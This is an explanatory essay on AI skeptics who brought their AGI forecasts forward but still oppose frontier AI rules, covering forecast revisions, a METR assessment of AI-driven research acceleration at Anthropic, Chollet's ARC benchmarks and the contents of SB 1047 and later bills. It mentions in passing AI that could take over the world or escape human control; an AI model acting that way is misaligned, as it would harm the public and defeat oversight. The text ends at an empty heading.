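# AI skeptics who brought their AGI forecasts forward and still oppose frontier AI rules

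## The argument that AGI is too far away to regulate for

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have argued for decades about when it might arrive, and since about 2023 legislators have argued about whether to write rules before it does. Some researchers and commentators who opposed new rules argued that AGI was too far away to need them. Several of them have since brought their forecasts forward but still oppose the rules.

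A forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term, because people use it differently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which is a higher bar than matching them. Some forecasters drop the term and ask when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that are now fully remote, which excludes physical work. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, prefers "human-level AI" because it is obviously vague, so listeners will ask "human-level at what?"

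A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters usually give it as a median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The median alone doesn't show how uncertain they are. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years. He also sees about a one in five chance of such AI within five years. Someone who heard only "2038" would probably think, wrongly, that Ord expects a quiet decade.

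A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. Frontier rules are legal duties for developers of these models, meant to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted weapons attack or a loss of human control over AI systems. They can require developers to write a safety plan, admit auditors or obtain a licence, and can limit training itself. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was an early attempt. Laws on bias, privacy or faked images are not frontier rules, and many opponents of frontier rules support them.

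### The timeline argument in premises

The objection from distance, or timeline argument, goes like this when somebody spells it out:

1. AGI is decades away.
2. The dangers that frontier rules address come only with AGI or something close to it.
3. Rules written long before a technology exists are badly designed and costly.
4. So frontier rules should wait.

In public debate the whole chain often shrinks to the word "premature".

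Premise 1 is a forecast, which new evidence about AI progress can strengthen or weaken from one month to the next. Premise 2 is a claim about risk, that systems well short of AGI cannot do the kind of harm that would justify the rules. Premise 3 is a claim about law, and the evidence for it comes from the history of regulation. A new model's strong test result is direct evidence about Premise 1, may be evidence about Premise 2, and is almost irrelevant to Premise 3.

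The argument was reasonable when people first made it. As Toner describes the debate before ChatGPT, one side thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. It wanted to start at once on safety research, company security and international agreement, because each might take years or decades. The other side saw no sign of very advanced AI in the next 30 years and wanted to spend the effort on harms already visible, such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner thinks this was a perfectly sensible thing to disagree about, whoever turned out to be right. Both sides accepted that the decision depended partly on when very advanced AI would arrive.

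The worry about early rules also has decent support, some of it from people who want more preparation. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformers, the neural-network design those models use. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, he expects that the leading companies and core techniques may be different. He concludes that anyone who takes long timelines seriously should be less keen on measures tailored to the details of today's world. A legislator writing technical standards in 2016 for the AI of 2026 would have had very little to base them on.

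But the argument also depends on an unstated premise, that legislators will see AGI coming and still have time to act. Suppose a serious set of rules takes five to ten years to negotiate, draft and staff. If AGI is forty years off, waiting does almost no harm. If it is fifteen years off, there is little time to spare, and if it is five, there is none. Ord doubts that legislators will get any warning. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until only the most hurried responses are possible.

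He also objects to how people use wide forecasts. A mayor told that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot carry on as if it won't just because "no eruption" is also a credible outcome. This is a problem for premise 1 as people usually state it. "AGI is decades away" sounds like a fact, but nearly every forecaster who publishes a full distribution gives some probability to AGI arriving in the next few years. The premise justifies waiting only if it means that the chance of early arrival is low enough to ignore, and a median of 2045 does not establish that.

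### What moved the forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It could write working code, answer questions in law and medicine and explain a joke without separate training for each. Forecasts shortened over the same period. Ord cites surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had presented at the top AI conferences. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the estimated time until unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers fell by about 30%. The average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year window. Neither source isolates the effect of GPT-4, and the researchers still disagreed widely, with 80% intervals that ran from years to centuries.

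Reasoning models came next. Developers train these language models to work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI's o1 (2024) and o3 (2025) are the best-known early examples. In training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Because the method needs answers that a program can check, the gains came fastest in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the technique is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in the choice of a new research direction. Most of the later argument about when AGI will arrive is about how far skill on checkable problems carries over to problems that are harder to check.

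By early 2026 many forecasters were relying on one chart from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cut its forecasters' estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The forecasters also now expected, more than a year earlier than before, an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Besides the chart, they cited the sudden usefulness and popularity of coding agents.

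### The METR report on Anthropic

The biggest shock came on 5 November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had let METR study how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and interviewed staff.

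METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. A narrower measurement, Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but warned that this estimate was also uncertain. It found that the AI was mostly assisting human researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions were still minor.

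METR treated the most startling number in the report as very weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but they had answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it had no confidence in this conclusion.

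Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the material was commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and he agreed with many of its conclusions. One skeptic of runaway AI progress complained that the report "is missing too much", which is fair. METR had also listed reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been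 unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress again.

Five days later the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. This matches a simple reading of the two estimates, since 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74. The same arithmetic applied to METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 gives about 1.2 and 2.4, so the estimate is much less certain than a single figure suggests. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

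The response forecasts two milestones, neither of which is quite AGI as defined above. A "superhuman AI researcher" is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters in the group now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. "Top-expert-dominating AI" would beat the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give that a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their methods give a wider range of dates than the headline forecast. One version of their main model, filtered to fit METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while a simple extrapolation from staff's estimates of their own productivity points to mid-2028. The response was written quickly because of the urgency, and it warns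 of possible modelling errors.

Other evidence from the same month is less dramatic. On 20 November METR published a wider set of tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the UC Berkeley faculty, told MIT Technology Review that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually work with AI. He finds that the length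 of real task AI can complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. His data include little or nothing from Anthropic, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they looked at.

The outcome of this exchange matters less to the timeline argument than one might think. Naam's data are a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive by 2027, but they give little reason to expect it as late as 2060, which is closer to what "decades away" requires.

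### What "long" has come to mean

Timelines were shortening well before the METR report. In April 2025 Toner published "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short". According to Forethought's summary, she argued that the meanings of "short" and "long" had changed. "Short" used to mean 10 to 20 years, and "long" meant no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all. By 2025 people with short timelines were talking about the next five years, and many staunch defenders of long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who is probably the best-known skeptic of current methods, is among those whose stated dates moved closer. Ord's example of someone with a long timeline is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045, about 20 years away. Erdil's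 forecast has also moved earlier since 2023.

A skeptic who now says "10 to 20 years" is giving the estimate that people worried about AGI used to give when they argued that preparation should start immediately because it is slow. One could accept that estimate and still reject frontier rules, either because preparation takes less time than they thought or because the rules are bad for reasons unrelated to dates. But then the opposition no longer rests on AGI being far away. Mother Jones reports that some observers who used to doubt the warnings have partly come to accept them since the METR findings. Others have shortened their forecasts but still oppose the rules, which raises the question of whether their opposition ever depended on the forecast.

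## What counts as a shortened forecast

A forecast counts as shortened when its date moves earlier while the definition of AGI, the conditions attached and the level of probability stay the same. Daniel Kokotajlo's revision in early 2026 is a clear example, since he kept the same milestone and moved its date roughly a year and a half earlier.

Skeptics' forecasts are often harder to track because many come from interviews, where people speak in round numbers. As a result, several kinds of change can be mistaken for a shortened forecast.

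### Changes that look like a shortening

People tend to give a horizon ("ten years away") instead of a date, and a horizon shrinks as time passes. Suppose someone gives a horizon of h₁ years in year s₁ and a horizon of h₂ years in year s₂. The predicted date has moved earlier by

(s₁ + h₁) − (s₂ + h₂) = (h₁ − h₂) − (s₂ − s₁)

A forecast has shortened by the drop in the predicted number of years until AGI, minus the years between the two statements. Someone who said "20 years" in 2016 and "10 years" in 2026 expected AGI in 2036 both times. Someone who said "20 years" in both years moved the date from 2036 to 2046.

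A new definition can move the date a long way too. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, from spring 2026, reports that the physicist who invented the term and the chief executive of Nvidia had both recently claimed that AGI was already here. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra that people would look back and place the creation of AGI at about that time, and perhaps credit that model. A skeptic who adopted Brockman's usage could move their forecast from 2040 to 2026 without expecting anything different of the machines. A skeptic who raises the bar whenever a system clears it could keep the date at 2040 while expecting much more capable systems by 2030 than before.

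Even a careful forecaster can seem to have changed a forecast by giving dates at different probability levels. Toby Ord's forecast is wide enough that he could honestly tell one interviewer that transformative AI might well come within five years and tell the next "2038". A journalist who had only those two remarks would report that he had changed his mind.

People often drop the conditions attached to a forecast when they repeat it. Yann LeCun has said his shorter dates depend on all his research plans succeeding, so quoting them without that condition presents a best case as a forecast.

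A vague forecast is evidence of a later shortening only if no fair reading of it includes the new date. "Decades away", said in 2025, could mean anything from about 2045 to the end of the century, so a speaker who later says "2045" may have meant that all along. The old long-timelines claim that Helen Toner described is firm enough to use because it set a minimum of 30 years. Anyone who made it in 2020 and now says 2040 has brought their forecast forward by at least ten years.

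### François Chollet, from ten years to five

François Chollet is an AI researcher who wrote the widely used deep learning library Keras and designed ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test machine intelligence. He is also one of the best-known critics of the idea that ever larger language models will become AGI. He is a good person to try the test on because he has a clear definition of AGI, has discussed it at length in recordings over several years, and has himself described his forecast as shorter.

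François Chollet gave no date for AGI when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in June 2024 (*Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, 2024), although the episode's heading, "LLMs won't lead to AGI", suggests a long timeline. He even used the phrase "near-term AGI", but his argument was about how to get there. He expected the most progress from whoever merged deep learning with program search, in which a computer tries out combinations of simple operations until one reproduces the examples. The closest he came to a number was his estimate that OpenAI had probably set progress back by 5 to 10 years, by ending the open publication of frontier research and drawing everyone into language models. That estimate doesn't show when he expected AGI to arrive.

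In an August 2025 interview, he said he had gone from expecting AGI in about ten years to expecting it in about five. If he held the ten-year view in June 2024, his forecast moved from about June 2034 to about August 2030, or three years and ten months earlier. The other fourteen months of the five-year difference are the time that passed between the two interviews.

Even the figure of roughly four years assumes when he held the earlier view. He didn't state that view in the 2024 interview, so the starting point comes from his later account of what he used to think. If he was remembering a view from 2023, the old date was 2033 and the shift is about three years. If he still thought "ten years" in early 2025, the shift is nearly five years.

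Rounding adds more uncertainty. "Ten" could stand for anything from 8 to 12 and "five" for 4 to 6. That would put the old date between 2032 and 2036 and the new one between 2029 and 2031, so he may have shortened his forecast by as little as one year or as much as seven. The new date is earlier in every case, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

According to an unconfirmed report, he forecast in 2021 that AGI would arrive in 10 to 20 years, or between 2031 and 2041. If the report is accurate, 2034 was already within his forecast range. The shift to 2030 would then be one year from the start of that range and six from the middle. His forecast might have moved gradually over those four years, from somewhere in the 2030s to the start of the decade.

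Chollet's most recent forecast on record is from Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a podcast episode of 27 March 2026 from the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He put AGI at "2030, early 2030s", which is the same as his August 2025 forecast or slightly later. His estimate of the time remaining fell from five years to about four because time had passed.

Retellings of this remark imply different probabilities of AGI by 2030. The show notes have a chapter called "AGI by 2030?". Summify's *François Chollet* is a machine-made summary that gets the name of his lab wrong, so it is weak evidence for anything precise. It includes both a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a statement that AGI could arrive as early as 2030. "By 2030" makes 2030 the latest date, while "as early as 2030" makes it the early end of a range. "2030, early 2030s" is closer to a central guess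 with a few years of room after it.

### Why he moved

Each ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules require only what a small child knows, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, but every puzzle is new, so memorised answers don't help. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%. Patel doubted that these people, who were paid workers on an online platform, were average.

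Chollet built the test around his definition of general intelligence as the ability to take on any problem and master it quickly from very little data. He distinguishes intelligence from skill, so in his view a model that stores more solution patterns becomes more skilful and useful but not more intelligent. He said such a model could automate almost anything as long as the conditions of the work never changed. His AGI date and Ege Erdil's date for the automation of remote jobs are therefore forecasts of different things, and comparing them does not show that Chollet is the more aggressive forecaster.

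Chollet's definition of AGI has stayed stable, which matters in deciding whether his forecast counts as shortened. Mike Knoop, who set up the ARC Prize with him, said in the 2024 interview that Chollet's original paper on ARC defined AGI by how efficiently a system acquires skills. The 2026 version of ARC still measures that efficiency.

In the 2024 interview, Chollet described what would change his mind. Patel told him that friends expected AGI within a couple of years. They thought scaling had already supplied most of what a model needed to know, and that reinforcement learning on successful chains of reasoning would fairly easily add deliberate thinking. Chollet answered that deliberate thinking was the hard part and that nobody had achieved it yet, but he called this an empirical question. He said he would reconsider if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly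 to a task unlike anything in its training data. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. When Patel asked whether a model that did so would put the field on track for AGI, he said, "Quite possibly, yes."

OpenAI's o3 came six months later. Simon Willison (2024) quoted Chollet's announcement of the result on his blog. The best score by a general model had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had, and that people would need to update all their intuitions about AI capabilities.

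o3 did not quite meet his condition. He had told Patel that he wanted to see 80% from a model whose training data did not explicitly anticipate the test, but OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC training puzzles, and only its very expensive setting passed 80%. In January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that ARC had been the simplest possible test of the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and that passing it showed a system had some of that ability but rather little about how close it was to human intelligence.

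He had named the relevant evidence in advance, and when a good part of it arrived sooner than he expected, he brought his date forward by about four years, as a forecaster should. The change leaves his criticism of language models largely intact. By Summify's account of the 2026 episode, he still thinks that scaling up deep learning is a wasteful route. He credits the success of coding agents to the ability of programs to check code automatically, and doubts that it reflects much more intelligence. His new lab, Ndea, looks for the shortest program that explains a set of data, and he puts the odds that this works at only about 10–15%. If the summary has that figure right, his 2030 date cannot depend on his own lab, so he must expect much of the progress to come from others, possibly including the companies whose approach he criticises.

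His date deserves some caution for another reason. Chollet, LeCun, the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton all argue that language models are missing something essential, but they disagree about what it is. Each has suggested at some point that his own programme could succeed fairly soon. Unless the answer is a mixture of their ideas, at least three of them are wrong about the missing ingredient. A researcher's estimate of how fast his own idea will work is probably the least reliable kind of timeline, including when it gets shorter.

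### After GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they are scored on how few actions they need compared with humans. Chollet said the best models scored below 1%. According to Semafor, he told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, so he had once again said what would count as progress before the results came in.

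The improvement took about five months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, gives the new model 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares this with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's headline figure was 99.9%. The two Astra scores differ because they used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize used its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, while OpenAI's figure came from an adapter that its rivals cannot use, according to Live Science. ARC Prize also warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because its games are closed and fully predictable worlds, unlike real life.

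According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet responded that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought his AGI forecast forward. This counts as a shortened forecast, but nobody can work out the new date, or how far the forecast moved, from "twice as fast". Halving the four years between 2026 and 2030 would give 2028, but the phrase describes a rate of progress, and much of what separates current systems from AGI may lie outside what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

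### What Chollet thinks about frontier rules

Chollet has shortened his forecast, but to count as a skeptic who did so and still opposes frontier rules, he would also need a position on the rules, preferably stated both before and after the change. The June 2024 interview contains nothing on regulation, although California's legislature was considering SB 1047 at the time. No statement of his on SB 1047 or on AI regulation in general has turned up since, though he may have made one.

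His other opinions don't show where he stands on frontier AI rules. He told Patel it was sad that the big labs no longer published their frontier research. Someone with that view might oppose licensing because it would entrench the same closed companies, or might support disclosure rules that force them to open up. In the March 2026 episode, according to Summify, he treated AI progress as inevitable and advised people to learn to use AI in their own fields. This was career advice, though it could be read as impatience with pauses. He has shortened his forecast but has no fixed policy position on record, so it would be a mistake to use him as evidence for or against the timeline argument.

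### Bryan Caplan's lost bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is harder to classify because he was publicly and measurably wrong about AI but may not have said anything about AGI. In January 2023, ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics exams. Caplan then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by early 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on an exam, and Caplan has since lost the bet, years before the deadline.

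This counts as a shortened forecast about exams because the milestone was precise, the deadline was a calendar date, and the event came early. Whether it also shortens his AGI forecast depends on how he thinks exam results relate to AGI, which the terms of the bet do not settle.

Two skeptics can lose the same bet about AI and exams by the same margin, yet only one may have much reason to change her AGI date. Under Bayes' rule, the size of the change depends on how much more likely she thinks early exam success is if AGI is coming soon. Take an imaginary skeptic who gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance. If she thinks early success on exams has a 30% chance of happening in worlds where AGI comes by 2040 and a 10% chance in worlds where it doesn't, the exam result should raise her probability to 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 43%. If she instead thinks that exams mostly test recall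 and fluent writing, she might put those chances at 12% and 10%, and the same result would raise her probability to only about 23%.

The second version is open to an obvious suspicion, since a skeptic can always decide after losing that the test never meant much. Looking at what the person said beforehand guards against this. Chollet had told Patel that an 80% score on ARC would quite possibly put AI on track for AGI, so he had already accepted that a high score would be a reason to revise his forecast. If Caplan had used ChatGPT's bad grade as an argument that AGI was far away, consistency would require him to take the good grade as an argument that it is nearer. But a bet about exam grades is not enough to assign him an AGI date, before or after. Listing him among the skeptics with shortened timelines would require two dated statements from him about AGI itself.

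### A checklist for dating a forecast

1. Find the recording or text in which the person made the forecast, and use its date. In October 2026 TechRadar ran Chollet's remark about OpenAI setting back AGI as a quote of the day. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, does mention the podcast that it came from, but a reader could easily take a remark from June 2024 for his reaction to the models of autumn 2026.
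2. Turn every horizon into a calendar year by adding it to the year of the statement.
3. Write down the speaker's definition of AGI next to each date. If the two definitions differ, stop there.
4. Note any condition, such as "if our research succeeds" or "if nobody slows down".
5. Decide whether the year is a median, a deadline or an earliest possibility. If the speaker didn't make this clear, record the exact words.
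6. If the earlier statement was a phrase, write down the earliest and latest years it could fairly mean, and count a shortening only if the new date comes before all of them.
7. Look for a dated record of the earlier view. People's memories of what they used to think are a poor substitute.
8. Allow a couple of years either way for round numbers like five and ten.
9. Record forecasts about exams, benchmarks and particular jobs separately from forecasts about AGI, and connect them only where the speaker did.

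## What counts as unchanged opposition

Skeptics who dislike frontier AI rules rarely hide it, but it can be hard to tell whether their opposition is unchanged because the rules keep changing. In 2024 the American debate was mostly about one California bill, SB 1047. By December 2026 three states had passed frontier laws, Congress had several bills before it, and a few politicians wanted to pause AI development. Someone who opposed frontier rules in both years may have been opposing different proposals.

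A person's opposition is unchanged if they rejected roughly the same duties on roughly the same developers before and after their forecast moved. Applying this test requires knowing what each proposal would make developers do.

### Transparency laws

The mildest frontier rules make developers publish their safety plans. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as one in which the state trusts developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards, while officials check their claims and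 collect evidence for later laws.

Legislators softened SB 53 before passing it. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes outside audits that would have started in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept risk assessments of models used internally out of public view.

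New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Even rules this light have opponents. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. It would also have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots, so the White House may not have been objecting only to the frontier rules.

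### Mandatory audits

A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditors check only whether a company is following its own safety framework, so a company can pass by following a weak one. In a stricter audit, the auditor would judge whether the framework is good enough, which requires a view on how much risk is acceptable. Someone could reasonably oppose stricter audits without objecting to the Illinois law.

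### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Most of the skeptics' recorded opposition to frontier rules concerns this bill, so its contents matter more than those of the other bills.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill, which covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A startup that spent $5 million adapting someone else's model would not have taken on a developer's duties.

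The purpose was to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

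None of these definitions depends on AGI. A model could be worse than people at most tasks and still give real help to someone building a weapon. The timeline argument therefore counts against SB 1047 only if its second premise is right, that systems well short of AGI cannot do this kind of harm.

The developer's duties followed the life of a model:

- Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. It had to publish the protocol, with sensitive parts removed.
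- Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Every year a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance, and from 2026 an outside auditor had to check the company's compliance.
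- After a safety incident, the developer had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general.

Other clauses protected whistleblowers and made operators of large computing clusters check who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 1047 was stronger than the later state laws because it used "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in negligence cases. A court could have considered how good a company's safety protocol was and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company that fully followed its own protocol could still have lost because the protocol was poor.

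The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop a violation.

A California Assembly committee analysis called SB-1047's requirements "not onerous", because developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments and had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. Critics interviewed in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) found the wording vague and feared that developers would be liable for what customers did with their models. One startup chief executive worried that officials could move the threshold up or down. Under the final text,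 a state agency could change the threshold number of operations starting in 2027, but could not extend the bill to newly trained models that cost less than $100 million.

SB 1047 also changed. Goldman's July 2024 article names the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the opponents. At that point the bill required executives to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new division of a state agency. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), amendments then removed the criminal penalties for perjury, dropped the new division, narrowed the scope for enforcement before any harm had happened, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with the softer "reasonable care". An objection from July may therefore have been to a provision that was gone by September.

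Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. In June 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was too early for this kind of regulation. After legislators adopted some of Anthropic's amendments, the company gave the bill measured support and warned that serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away.

### Federal bills with emergency powers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new one it deploys. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.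 Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Most other violations would cost up to $1 million a day, even if no one had been harmed.

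A critic could consistently prefer either California's SB 1047 or the FRONTIER Act, because the FRONTIER Act isn't simply a stronger SB 1047. Under SB 1047, officials had to go to court to stop a release, but the bill itself banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk. After a first look at the FRONTIER Act, the commentator thezvi complained in *AI #179 Part 2* that the act had no requirement to bring catastrophic risk below any given level.

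The federal proposal has gone through three versions in six months. The June draft, then called the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers, with no end date. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which stronger state laws would survive. The full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

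The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Even so, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of the three speakers on a December panel did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. The third expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

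A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply when a system used more than $100 million in training compute and brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill is also waiting in committee.

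### Licences, pauses and treaties

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it operates or releases a model. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a framework for one on 1 October 2026, though it is not yet a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

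A pause would stop some or all development for a time, and a treaty would extend such limits to other countries. The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, asked for a halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Calls have since grown broader. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions proposals to ban superintelligence and an incoming member of Congress who wants to pause AI development. Someone who says "I oppose a pause" could therefore be opposing a six-month delay or a permanent ban.

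### What a critic has rejected

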